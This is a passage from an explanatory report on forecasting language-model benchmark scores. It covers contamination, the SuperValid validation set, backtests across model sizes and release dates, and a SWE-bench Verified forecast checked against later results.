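If the parts are independent, averaging three benchmarks cuts the variance to a third. Suppose instead that some developers trained on a collection of web pages containing all three test sets and others didn't. A model that gains on one benchmark will then usually gain on the other two, which could push the correlation to 0.8. Averaging would then remove only 13% of the variance. Adding more benchmarks from the same collection hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 36 × 0.8, or 28.8.

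Averaging several benchmarks reduces the noise from the choice of questions, because each benchmark contains different questions. If each has 1,000 questions and a model scores 60% on each, the standard error is about 1.5 points for one benchmark and 0.9 for the average of three. A domain average can therefore look precise even when a leak shared by the benchmarks has shifted it by several points.

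### Two models that change places

Suppose a developer trains a model on each of two data recipes to choose between them. Model A's training data includes many exercises in the style of benchmark 1. The numbers in brackets are the specific parts, and the example leaves out noise.

| Model | Domain skill | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 70 (+12) | 55 (−3) | 52 (−6) | 59 |
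| B | 63 | 64 (+1) | 63 (0) | 62 (−1) | 63 |

Model A leads model B by 6 points on benchmark 1, but B leads by 4 points on the average across the mathematics benchmarks. With 1,000 questions, a 6-point gap is nearly three standard errors, so more testing on benchmark 1 would only confirm that A is ahead there. A's recipe is the better choice for a high score on benchmark 1, but a developer who wants a model that is better at mathematics overall would do better with B's.

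Wang and Heckel found that GSM8K and MathQA, both sets of mathematical word problems, rank the same models differently. GSM8K requires a written answer, while MathQA is multiple choice. The two rankings agreed much better after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same reinforcement learning on each benchmark. Before that training, GSM8K and a set of altered GSM8K problems already ranked the models alike.

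Zhang and colleagues compared the rankings of 61 models on GSM8K and MathQA before and after equal fine-tuning. For the models as released, Kendall's tau between the two benchmarks was 0.55, which means that roughly 22% of pairs of models were in opposite orders on the two benchmarks. After fine-tuning, tau was 0.84 and the share fell to 8%. Most of the difference in rankings therefore seems to come from unequal preparation rather than from the benchmarks testing different kinds of mathematics.

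### How SuperValid builds its text

The averaging argument applies to scores, but a forecaster who uses validation loss needs text. A passage in the style of one benchmark is easier to predict for models that trained on that style, so the loss on it has a specific part too. Sun and colleagues, a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, designed SuperValid in 2026 to reduce this part by writing new text about the skills behind several benchmarks. Their procedure has four steps:

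1. **Extract the concepts.** A Qwen3 model reads a benchmark question and lists up to six search terms that someone would need to understand to answer it. The instructions rule out vague terms and bare numbers.
2. **Retrieve related text.** A search tool looks for each term in FineWeb, a public corpus of web pages.
3. **Filter.** A DeepSeek model answers yes or no to whether each retrieved text really concerns the concept.
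4. **Expand.** The Qwen3 model rewrites the surviving text as a list of key concepts, further related facts, and multiple-choice questions with answers and explanations. The questions vary in difficulty, and the instructions forbid copying the source.

In one example, the benchmark question is which condition an obese person with a breathing-related sleep disorder most likely has, and the answer is sleep apnoea. The search finds a web page about depression, anxiety and sleep apnoea. The final text explains sleep apnoea and includes questions such as which combination of symptoms suggests it. The validation loss is the average loss over all of this final text, including the explanations.

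Sun and colleagues applied the procedure to 16 benchmarks in six domains and obtained 86,102 samples.

| Domain | Benchmarks | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | C-Eval, CMMLU, MMLU | 19,813 |
| Basic mathematics | MGSM, CMath, a Chinese high-school entrance examination | 12,572 |
| Intermediate mathematics | CollegeMath, MATH, the Chinese university entrance examination | 21,711 |
| Code generation | MBPP, MBPP Plus, BIRD-SQL | 3,871 |
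| Code completion | HumanEval, HumanEval Plus | 3,237 |
| Reasoning | HellaSwag, PIQA | 24,898 |

They define a model's skill in a domain as its unweighted average score over the benchmarks listed. Averaging removes less benchmark-specific variation in some domains than in others because some benchmarks share problems. HumanEval Plus uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, so a leak of those problems affects both, and the code completion domain is in effect a single benchmark. MBPP Plus likewise reuses problems from MBPP. If those two have the same benchmark-specific variation and BIRD-SQL's is independent, averaging the three scores leaves 5/9 of that variance, compared with 1/3 if all three were independent.

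### What Sun and colleagues found

They measured the loss and scores of 14 open base models and fitted a sigmoid for each domain. They report an average squared error of 0.00151 across all settings, with scores from 0 to 1, so a typical error is about 3.9 percentage points.

When the procedure was run again with only CollegeMath questions as seeds, the loss on the resulting text fitted the models' domain skill less well than the loss on text seeded by all three intermediate mathematics benchmarks. This held for skill in intermediate mathematics and for skill outside it.

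This result is weaker evidence for domain-level sets than it seems. The targets were domain averages, which favours the set built to predict them, so the comparison doesn't show which text would better predict a CollegeMath score. It also covers only one benchmark in one domain. The wider set probably has more samples too, since it starts from more questions. The success outside mathematics may only mean that strong models tend to be strong at everything, in which case any sensible text would separate them from weak ones.

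In a second experiment, in the knowledge domain, Sun and colleagues left out parts of the procedure. In one version they measured loss on the retrieved web text without rewriting it, and in the other they measured it on the benchmark questions with the correct answers filled in.

| Validation text | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.000673 | 2.6 points |
| Retrieved web text | 0.00231 | 4.8 points |
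| Benchmark text with answers | 0.00729 | 8.5 points |

The reported 95% interval of 3.1 points for the full method looks too narrow, because a typical error of 2.6 points would normally give an interval of about 5 points either side.

Benchmark text did poorly in Sun and colleagues' study, but Yandex's selected benchmark data ranked models almost as well as code did. One possible reason is that Yandex ranked models it had trained itself, which may have had similar exposure to the benchmarks, whereas Sun and colleagues' 14 models come from five developers.

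### A change of data in the middle of training

The main evidence for preferring SuperValid to an IID validation set comes from runs in which the training data changes. Sun and colleagues trained a model on 2 trillion tokens and raised the share of synthetic data after the first trillion. They recorded the IID and SuperValid losses every 25 billion tokens, then fitted one sigmoid to each half of the run and measured the gap between the curves where the halves meet. The gap was large for the IID loss, while the SuperValid curves joined almost smoothly.

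Developers do make such changes. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025), Ant Group's technical report on its Ling 2.0 models, describes general pretraining on 20 trillion tokens in two equal parts, with the share of mathematics, code and other reasoning data rising from 32% to 46% in the second.

But the experiment covers only one run and one kind of change. The validation text is synthetic and full of questions and answers. If the added training data was similar, it would lower the SuperValid loss and raise the benchmark scores together, and the curves would join smoothly even if wider skill had not improved as much. This is plausible because, according to the Ling report, Ant Group raised scores on MMLU, CMMLU and C-Eval, the three benchmarks in SuperValid's knowledge domain, by rewriting web text into encyclopedia-style articles, summaries, and questions and answers. A more demanding test would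 switch to data that improves only one of the three measures: SuperValid loss, benchmark scores or wider skill.

In another comparison, Sun and colleagues trained three models with different architectures and data mixtures. The IID loss did not track C-Eval scores across the three models, and neither did a version that follows Ge and colleagues in weighting each token by its relevance to the skill. The SuperValid loss tracked the scores better. However, the token weights were learned from only two of the runs, which is little data.

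Sun and colleagues also trained a series of small models with between 10 and 324 million active parameters. The SuperValid loss fell smoothly as compute increased, so a forecaster could in principle use it for both curves of a two-stage forecast. But they tested the two curves separately, on different models.

### Errors on the models used for fitting

Sun and colleagues fitted each sigmoid by minimising squared error, reported the squared error on the same models, and describe no held-out models. With 14 models and two fitted parameters, this understates the error only slightly. In theory, the squared error for new models from the same population would be larger by a factor of about (14 + 2)/(14 − 2), or 1.33. The typical error in the knowledge domain, which is the square root of the squared error, would then rise from 2.6 to 3.0 points.

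The larger risk is that new models won't resemble the 14. Eight of these are Qwen models, the largest of which has 30 billion parameters, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion and Kimi K2 has just over a trillion. The lower part of each curve therefore comes mostly from one family and the upper part from others, so the fit can't separate the effect of size from differences between families.

Tokenizers are one such difference, because Sun and colleagues used per-token losses. Suppose two models predict the text equally well, at 0.58 bits per byte, but one has a tokenizer that averages 4 bytes per token and the other 4.5. Their losses are 1.6 and 1.8 nats per token. The example link from the first section, with a = 6 and b = 2.0, would turn these into scores of 0.94 and 0.83. The good fit suggests that the real differences were smaller than in this example. Using losses per byte would show how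 much tokenizers mattered, with almost no extra work.

Sun and colleagues concede that they created the validation text starting from the benchmarks it is used to predict. For instance, the concepts come from MMLU questions, and MMLU is part of the average that the loss is meant to predict. This isn't a problem for a forecaster who wants to predict that average, but the results can't show whether the loss would predict a knowledge benchmark that wasn't used to create the text.

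### Had the models seen the source text?

A model may already have seen the content of an OOD text. FineWeb was public before developers trained most of the 14 models. According to the *GLM-4.5* (2025) technical report, that family's training data includes FineWeb-2, a multilingual companion to FineWeb, and pages the company crawled itself. The Ling report compares its English web data with FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from FineWeb, but doesn't list FineWeb as a source.

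A model can have trained on the same pages even if its developer never downloaded FineWeb, because FineWeb comes from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers use. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) compared FineWeb-Edu with DCLM, another filtered selection from Common Crawl. Of the 1,000 websites that contribute most to each, 368 appear on both lists, although the two datasets can take different pages from the same site.

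Exposure to web pages in training probably also differs between models. The GLM developers sorted web pages by quality and repeated the best group more than three times in training. A clear explanation of sleep apnoea might fall in that group. This could be one reason the retrieved web text predicted scores less well than the rewritten version. Rewriting removes wording a model may have memorised, though a model trained on the page has still been exposed to the facts.

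### Does text written by Qwen favour Qwen models?

A Qwen model wrote the final text, and most of the fitted models are also Qwen models. Language models can easily predict their own writing. *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) compared that model's output with human text from four datasets, and the model's output had substantially lower perplexity in every case.

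Some of this advantage isn't specific to the model that wrote the text, because text written by one model is also easier for other models to predict. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three models rewrite personal stories and measured the perplexity under GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Perplexity fell from 22.8 for the original stories to 17.7 for rewrites by GPT-5.4, 20.7 for those by Claude Sonnet and 21.8 for those by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The largest drop equals about 0.25 nats per token. An equal drop in every model's loss wouldn't change the forecast, so only an extra drop for Qwen models would cause an error.

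The evidence for such a discount is indirect, since the relevant studies measure benchmark scores and preferences between texts. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that models score better on tests they wrote, mainly in machine translation. The bias remained when the researchers controlled for the variety of the test texts. When a model also graded the answers, the biases from writing the test and from grading it added up, and each model ranked itself first. *Silencer* (2025) also reports a bias towards the model that generated a benchmark and traces it to several causes.

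*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found no detectable premium for a model's own text when models choose between texts. The earlier studies it reviews had mixed results. One study of four open model families found that judges favoured other models from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, while another found no self-preference but couldn't rule out effects below 13 points.

SuperValid could understate the Qwen models' losses without anyone noticing. If the losses of the smaller models, which are mostly Qwen, were 0.05 too low, their points would move closer to those of the large models from other families. The fitted curve would become steeper with little increase in squared error, and it would predict too large a gain from the next reduction in loss. A test would be to have a DeepSeek or GLM model rewrite the same retrieved pages and see whether the Qwen models' losses rise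 relative to the others.

### Isolating contamination

Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker results of text from a single benchmark to question templates and narrow coverage. Leaked questions could produce the same pattern. Some of the 14 models may have trained on MMLU questions, which would lower the loss on benchmark text for those models only. No published comparison separates these causes.

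An experiment could do so by deliberately adding test questions to the training data. Researchers would take an open model that can already do some college mathematics, in several sizes, and continue training three copies of each size. The first copy would get clean text. The second would get the same text plus the CollegeMath test questions with answers, and the third would get the same text plus the test questions of all three mathematics benchmarks. The researchers would then measure each copy's loss on two validation sets of equal size, one seeded by CollegeMath and one by all three benchmarks. They would use matched holdouts to measure each copy's actual skill.

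If contamination explains why benchmark-level and domain-level sets lead to different conclusions, the two validation sets should do about equally well on the clean copies, and the CollegeMath set should do worse only on copies where CollegeMath leaked. If the CollegeMath set already does worse on the clean copies, its narrow coverage or format is enough to explain the result. The copies with all three leaks would show how much a domain-level set helps a forecaster when averaging can't offset the contamination.

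Format has to be checked separately, and the equal fine-tuning used by Zhang and colleagues is a good example to follow. If fine-tuning the clean copies on multiple-choice mathematics closed the remaining gap, that would suggest the gap came from format rather than coverage.

### When a single benchmark is the right target

Sometimes a forecast should include the part of a score that is specific to one benchmark. Suppose a company has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 70 on benchmark 1. Model A from the earlier example would trigger the safeguards and model B wouldn't, although B is better at mathematics. A forecast from the domain average would put A at 59 and miss the event. When a safeguard, a leaderboard place or a contract bonus depends on one score, the forecaster has to predict that score, including format effects and leaks, even though tying a decision to it may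 be unwise.

A single benchmark can also give a cleaner measurement. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) estimates a model's ability from which questions it answers correctly and how hard each question is. The researchers applied this method to the answers of 102 language models on six benchmarks. Fitting each benchmark separately worked better than using one ability shared by all six or a version with several abilities. They wanted to track models during pretraining, where small differences between checkpoints matter.

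Forecasting a whole domain is usually more useful than forecasting one benchmark for decisions about what models can do outside the test. Someone who wants to know when models could check engineering calculations cares more about general math ability than about CollegeMath scores. Training can also raise scores on a benchmark's unseen questions without raising scores on related tests, as it did with MuSR, so even a perfect forecast of one benchmark score may not predict the underlying skill well.

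### Domains and averages are also choices

A domain-level forecast depends on which benchmarks someone chooses to group together. Sun and colleagues put HellaSwag and PIQA in a single reasoning domain, while Zhang and colleagues put HellaSwag with common sense and PIQA with physics, biology and chemistry. Sun and colleagues also put MBPP and HumanEval in different domains, even though both require models to write short Python functions.

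Benchmarks that seem to belong together don't always agree closely. For the models as released, Zhang and colleagues found less agreement between their two mathematics benchmarks (0.55) than between mathematics and common sense (0.64). After equal fine-tuning, the mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other more than with any other category, so in this case the mathematics label fit the models' potential better than it fit their scores as released.

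The comparison also depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. In the two-model example, A overtakes B if benchmark 1 counts for more than 60% of the average and the other two share the rest. Equal weights are a convention, and others can be learned. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) fits a weight to each of 21,065 questions so that the weighted total ranks models in the same order as a chosen target. In one experiment, the target was the score a reward model gave each model's answers to a separate set of instructions. A forecaster with a clear purpose could choose weights to suit it, but should do so before seeing which models they favour.

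### Letting the scores define the domains

Another option is to look for groups in the scores themselves. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied principal component analysis to the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight standard benchmarks. This method finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component explained nearly 80% of the variation and the first three about 97%.

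The first is close to a general average of all eight benchmarks. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming. With S₁, S₂ and S₃ for a model's values on these components and C for its training compute, the approach has three parts:

benchmark result ≈ γ₁S₁ + γ₂S₂ + γ₃S₃

each S ≈ θ × log C + ν

log-odds of the result on a new task ≈ β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

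Each benchmark has its own weights γ, and each model family has its own θ and ν, so families can share the same few skills but differ in how much skill they get from the same compute. The fitted weights β indicate which skills a new task requires, so nobody has to assign it to a domain by hand. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that the components depend heavily on the choice of models and benchmarks.

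Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the main component is largely a proxy for model size, and that the method counts measurement error as capability. In his alternative, model size influences a few underlying capabilities, which then determine the scores with some error. When he applied this to results from a public leaderboard, the main component disappeared.

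The smaller components, which look like separate abilities in mathematics or code, may also partly reflect which developers trained their models on such tasks. When Zhang and colleagues gave all their models equal fine-tuning, the share of variation explained by the first component rose from 70% to 86%, and from 74% to 93% among Qwen models alone.

A leak shared by several benchmarks is even harder to recognise. Suppose domain skill has a variance of 100 across models, and three benchmarks each have a specific part with a variance of 36. If the specific parts are independent, the benchmarks correlate at 100/136, or 0.74, and the first principal component explains 82% of the variation. If a shared leak makes the specific parts correlate at 0.8, the benchmarks correlate at 0.95 and the first component explains 96%, so the three benchmarks look like a better-defined domain. The scores alone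 can't separate the shared leak from the skill, so the forecaster needs outside evidence, such as a search of the training data or a matched holdout.

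## How well have forecasts held on models and benchmarks they were not fitted to?

A fitted curve usually has smaller errors on the points used to fit it than on new models, because fitting chooses the parameters that keep the errors on those points small. The errors that Sun and colleagues report for SuperValid come from the same 14 models they used for fitting, so they don't measure how well it forecasts. Measuring that requires a backtest, which means fitting the curve to some of the data and scoring it on the rest.

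In one experiment, Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a model's number of parameters and training tokens. The mean absolute error was 0.0087 on the runs used for fitting and 0.0182 on the held-out runs. They also compared their two-parameter power law with a more flexible curve that can bend once as it rises. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, the flexible curve fitted the existing models more closely, with a typical error of 0.007 against 0.011 for the power law. But it predicted the larger models less well, with a mean relative error of 2.7% against 2.0%.

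### Three ways to hold data back

A forecaster can leave the largest models, the latest models or a whole benchmark out of the fit. Each choice tests a different assumption and can reveal a different kind of contamination.

| Held back | Assumption under test | Contamination it can reveal | Contamination it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models | The curve continues at higher compute | A leak whose effect changes abruptly with size | A leak with a similar or smoothly growing effect at every size |
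| Latest models | The curve survives new training methods | A leak that starts or stops between the two periods | A leak present throughout, or one that grows steadily |
| A whole benchmark | General ability predicts this score | A leak of that benchmark alone | A leak shared with the other benchmarks |

The misses in the last column are the dangerous ones because a contaminated forecast looks accurate in the backtest, as in the earlier example where each new model had memorised more of the benchmark than the one before.

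A failed backtest doesn't show why the forecast was wrong. If the latest models score above the forecast curve, they may have been trained on the test questions or on similar ones, or their capabilities may have improved more than predicted.

Holding back a whole benchmark is hard because a forecaster needs some scores on it to know how difficult it is. Pimpale and colleagues left the target benchmark out when they computed the main component of the other scores, but they still used older models' scores on the target to fit the sigmoid that links the two. On newer models, the typical error of this link was 6.8 points, compared with 8.0 when they replaced the main component with ratings from public head-to-head votes, 10.2 with training compute and 14.6 with release date. A new model's scores on other benchmarks therefore help considerably in predicting its score on the target, though some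 of that help could come from leaks that the benchmarks have in common.

### Holding back the largest models

In the comparison described in the first section, Krajewski and colleagues backtested direct and two-stage forecasts on larger models. The full experiment included 130 runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters. The table gives the mean relative error, in per cent, of their two direct curves on the larger models.

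| Benchmark | Power law | Curve with one bend |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| HellaSwag | 3.7 | 2.2 |
| LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage) | 3.5 | 0.6 |
| TriviaQA | 6.2 | 10.1 |
| HumanEval | 5.1 | 8.3 |
| GSM8K | 9.7 | 13.9 |
| Average of all 12 benchmarks | 4.7 | 5.0 |

The two curves perform about equally well over all 12 benchmarks, and each has the smaller error on six. The power law has a clearer advantage over two-stage forecasts. Its average error is about 2%, while theirs is more than 6%, whether the link is logistic or linear. But in that comparison, the averages for the two direct curves equal their averages over just five benchmarks: ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, SciQ (science questions), PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore seems to leave out GSM8K and the coding tests, where the direct curves did worse. It is good evidence only for direct forecasts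 of multiple-choice scores that are already above chance.

On average, direct curves fit the training data better than two-stage curves in Krajewski and colleagues' results, although they write that two-stage curves often fit better. The direct curves explain 98.6% and 99.3% of the variation in the fitted scores, compared with 94.3% and 97.4% for the two-stage curves. Part of the two-stage method's disadvantage may be due to this poorer fit.

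The result also depends on the compute cutoff that separates the runs used for fitting from those used for testing. When Krajewski and colleagues moved the cutoff, the errors of the direct curves stayed fairly stable, while the two-stage errors varied more and were often higher. Each benchmark also had a minimum amount of compute below which the fits became brittle. A backtest at a single cutoff may look accurate by luck, so it is worth repeating the test at several. The error measured over a 6.7-fold increase in compute is also a poor guide to the error over a 1,000-fold increase.

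Every run in this backtest used the same mixture of 75% web text, 15% code and 10% worked mathematics. If the mathematics includes problems close to those in GSM8K, all the models were trained on them in the same proportion, and holding back the largest models won't reveal the contamination. Krajewski and colleagues also trained a series on web text alone, and those models scored at chance on mathematics and code. A curve fitted to the first series would have been useless for predicting the second, however well it did in its own backtest.

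### Holding back the latest models

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* is a backtest across time on thousands of models. Most are versions of open models that someone has fine-tuned, and their scores come from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. The researchers don't predict the average score. They estimate the score that only the top 2% of models exceed, given the compute that went into pretraining the underlying base model. This upper quantile follows a sigmoid:

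q(C) = y₀ + H / (1 + exp(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

Here C is the compute, y₀ the floor, and y₀ + H the ceiling. The loss penalises scores above the curve more heavily than scores below it, which places the curve near the top of the scores. A model one point above the curve adds as much to the loss as a model 49 points below it, since 0.98/0.02 = 49.

One could instead draw the curve through the best score at each level of compute. But the best of 200 models will usually beat the best of 20 even if nobody has learned anything new, and a single contaminated model can set the record. One fine-tuned version of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard, while the next best model built on the same base scored 36%. The researchers did not investigate why. An upper quantile is less sensitive to a case like this, but it does not protect against a leak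 that has reached more than a few per cent of the models.

They divided the models into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the last in March 2025. They then fitted the curve on each of the first three and tested it on the next. Their main measure is the coverage error:

coverage error = share of new models at or below the curve − 0.98

On four of the six benchmarks (BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR), the coverage error stayed within 2 percentage points. On MATH Level 5 (the hardest MATH problems), and to a lesser extent on IFEval (a test of following instructions), more new models than expected scored above the curve fitted to the first period.

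An error of −2 points means that 4% of new models lie above the curve, twice the intended share. The error can never exceed +2 points, because at most 100% of models can lie below the curve. Even a curve set at a score of 100% for every level of compute would therefore have an error of only +2 points. The loss used for fitting is more informative here because it penalises a curve that is too high. On the following period, the sigmoid's loss was 21% lower than that of a flat line that ignores compute. So compute helps to predict the top scores, though the improvement over a very crude forecast is modest.

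The test was also fairly easy for two reasons. The researchers compared periods only where their ranges of compute overlapped, so they never extrapolated to larger models. Many models in one period also share a base model with those in the previous period. Versions of Llama 3 8B account for at least 113 models in every period. If that base model's pretraining data included a benchmark's questions, the models built on it could keep the advantage in all four periods, and the coverage would still look right.

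A harder test used about 2,400 models that were not on the leaderboard, with release dates up to March 2026. The old curves stayed above nearly all of the best scores. The main exception was again MATH Level 5, where several models from new families scored far above the curve, mostly at high compute. Like the first test, this one cannot show that a curve is too high, because such a curve would also stay above the new scores.

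The shift on MATH can be very large. The researchers' sigmoid, fitted to all periods together, puts the attainable score at 54% for 10^24 FLOPs. In a separate analysis by model size and date, they estimate that the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. Training a model of that size on 13 trillion tokens takes roughly 10^24 FLOPs. The two estimates come from different formulas, so the 40-point gap is only a rough guide, but a forecaster who relied on compute alone could have missed most of the improvement. The backtest can't show how much of the improvement came from better reasoning and how much from practice on competition problems or leaks.

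An older version of the leaderboard, which included GSM8K and TruthfulQA, shows clearer problems. Scores on several of its benchmarks jumped between the first and second periods, then stopped rising by the third. In the third period, extra compute brought little or no gain on any benchmark except MMLU. The researchers conclude that these benchmarks were either too old or badly contaminated. Saturation and contamination both flatten the curve of score against compute, because both let small models catch up with large ones.

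### Checking one benchmark against another

The same researchers tried to detect a leak by comparing two mathematics tests. AIME 2025 is a competition for American high-school students, held in February 2025. MATH-500 is older than all the models they compared. Only models released after the competition could have trained on its published questions. If the questions leaked into their training data, these models should do better on AIME 2025 than their MATH-500 scores imply.

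The researchers assume that both scores are sigmoids in the logarithm of compute. The log-odds of each score are then a straight line in log compute, and so each is a straight line in the other. This gives the regression

log-odds(AIME 2025) = α + β × log-odds(MATH-500) + γ × late

where "late" is 1 for models released after the competition and 0 for the others. A positive γ means that later models do better on AIME 2025 than expected. Using the 90 models in the range of MATH-500 scores that both groups share, the researchers found a positive γ with a p-value of 0.15. They see no clear evidence of inflation but don't rule out a modest amount.

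The data don't rule out more than a slight shift. If the p-value is two-sided, the estimate is about 1.44 standard errors above zero, and its 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to 2.4 times the estimate. If the estimate of γ were 0.3, for example, a later model expected to score 50% would score 57%, with a 95% interval from 47% to 67%. With this amount of data, a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a shift only if the true shift were nearly twice the estimate.

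A larger sample would still not reveal inflation that affects both tests. Suppose that β is 1 and that clean models with 80% on MATH-500 score 40% on AIME 2025. A later model has the same skill, but leaks add 0.5 to its log-odds on both tests, so it scores 87% on MATH-500 and 52% on AIME 2025. The regression predicts that same AIME score from the MATH-500 score, so γ is zero even though the leak added 12 points. If later models had memorised more of MATH-500 than earlier ones, γ would be too low and might not reveal a leak of AIME 2025.

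A positive γ wouldn't prove a leak either. Developers who train models on competition problems may raise AIME scores more than MATH-500 scores without using any AIME 2025 questions. The assumption behind the regression is also doubtful for leading models. In an appendix to *Prescriptive Scaling*, scores on MATH Level 5 and on a mock version of the AIME do not rise with compute among frontier models whose compute is known. The two tests may still be closely related through general mathematical ability, but that doesn't follow from the sigmoids in compute.

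### A forecast of SWE-bench Verified

A published forecast is a stricter test than a backtest, because a backtest uses existing data and the people who run it may know roughly how things turned out. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues predicted how well language models would do at the start of 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Each task comes from an issue, such as a bug report, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the project's code so that a set of tests passes.

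The forecast has two steps. The first is a straight line from release date to Elo, a rating that Chatbot Arena calculates from people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Pimpale and colleagues fitted this line only to frontier models, meaning those that had a higher rating than every earlier model. The second step is a sigmoid from Elo to the benchmark score, fitted to all the models:

Elo = c × date + d

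score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(e × Elo + f)))

They chose this approach after a backtest on 38 models and the same six leaderboard benchmarks as in *Prescriptive Scaling*. They sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. For each group after the first, they fitted the curves on all earlier groups and tested them on that group. They counted only the errors on frontier models. The table shows the typical error in percentage points.

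| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Main component of other benchmarks | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The main component did slightly better than Elo, but many frontier models lack scores on some of the other benchmarks, whereas nearly all have an Elo rating. Pimpale and colleagues caution that the backtest contains few frontier models and that some of its test windows cover only two months, whereas their forecast looked almost a year ahead. The six benchmarks also consist of questions and instructions, so the backtest did not test whether the method works for agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps.

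An agent's score depends heavily on the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the tasks with a simple program that offered a command line, Python and a file editor. The best published result with the same model was 62.2%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts, one for models in their simple program and one for the best published combination of model and program.

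| | Forecast for January 2026 | Date at which 90% was expected |
|---|---|---|
| Simple program | 54% | January 2028 |
| Best published results | 87% | March 2026 |

In another passage, they give 55% and 85% for early 2026. The 95% interval for the second date runs from October 2025 to September 2027. Their data came mostly from models that improved through pretraining, before developers began training models to reason at length, so they thought the forecast might be too low.

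### What the models scored

The forecast for January 2026 was somewhat too high. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, published on 23 February 2026, reports that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% over the previous six months. The best score in January was therefore at most 80.9%, about 6 points below the forecast. That gap is well within the backtest's typical error of 9.5 points. A forecast of no improvement on 62.2% would have been about 19 points too low. These scores don't test the 54% forecast, which applies only to the simple program.

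The method predicted the score well over 11 months, although one forecast is a very small sample. But the same post gave two reasons to doubt that the score still measured programming ability.

OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that reject working solutions. Those 82 problems make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark. A news summary, Whale Alert's *OpenAI audit says popular SWE-bench Verified benchmark is ‘contaminated’ by broken tests* (2026), gives the main causes. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require particular function names that the task never mentions. In another 18.8%, they check for features unrelated to the task.

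Models had also trained on some of the problems and their solutions. According to Whale Alert, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Claude Opus and Gemini models reproduced exact fixes. This is strong evidence of exposure, especially when the fixes are long or unusual, but it doesn't show how many points the exposure added to the models' scores. Moen (2026), in *OpenAI Abandons SWE-bench Verified After Finding 59% of Failed Tests Were Flawed*, quotes OpenAI as saying that improvements "increasingly reflect how much the model was exposed to the benchmark" in training.

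OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified and competes on it, so it isn't a neutral judge of the benchmark. But the research organisation Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

### Broken tests and leaked solutions

A broken test lowers a model's score, because the model can solve the task and still fail, while a leaked solution raises it. The two faults also interact. A model exposed to the original fix may reproduce the function name that a broken test requires, and so pass a test that most good programmers would fail.

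If a model without any exposure fails all 82 faulty problems, it can solve at most 418 of the 500, or 83.6%. The forecast of 87% was above this limit. A model would have to pass at least 17 of the faulty problems to reach 87%, and at least 32 to reach 90%. It might pass some by happening to choose the expected name, but passing many would be better evidence of exposure than of skill. The limit is approximate because some faulty tests may accept the most natural solution, and OpenAI looked only at problems that models tended to fail.

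Pimpale and colleagues assumed that scores could rise to 100%. The table illustrates the effect of this assumption by extending a sigmoid through two invented scores, 30% and 55%, for models one step apart on the Elo scale.

| Ceiling | Score after one more step | Score after two more steps |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78% | 91% |
| 83.6% | 73% | 80% |

The two sigmoids agree on the existing models but differ by 5 points at the next step and 11 at the one after. A wrong ceiling could explain the whole 6-point miss, even if models' abilities had grown exactly as predicted. The interval for the date of reaching 90% doesn't account for uncertainty about the ceiling, because Pimpale and colleagues calculated it by resampling the models in their data with the ceiling fixed.

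The reported 80.9% is also compatible with very different levels of skill. Suppose that, because of exposure, the best model passes a share m of the problems it would otherwise fail, including faulty ones. Its clean score is then (0.809 − m)/(1 − m), as in the earlier examples. Dividing that score by 0.836 gives the model's success rate on the problems not found faulty.

| Assumed m | Clean score | Success rate on the other 418 problems |
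|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80.9% | 97% |
| 20% | 76% | 91% |
| 50% | 62% | 74% |

The best model could solve almost every problem that has a fair test if there was no exposure, but it would fail a quarter of them if exposure was 50%. The published score doesn't show which is closer to the truth, and repairing the tests would not remove any exposure.

### Scoring a forecast whose target has lost its meaning

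The simplest way to score the SWE-bench forecast is to compare it with the published score, which it missed by about 6 points. Pimpale and colleagues predicted a benchmark score, and the faults in that score also affected the decisions people based on it, so this is a fair test of how well the method predicts published results. The comparison does not show that the method successfully forecast programming ability, because nobody knows how much of the rise from 62.2% came from exposure.

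A second way is to repair the target by dropping the faulty problems and recalculating the scores. But OpenAI chose the problems for its audit because models failed them, so the audit won't find tests that are too lenient and accept wrong solutions. Removing only the faults that hurt models makes the new scores too high. A fair repair would require auditing a random sample of all 500 problems, including those that models pass, and estimating exposure.

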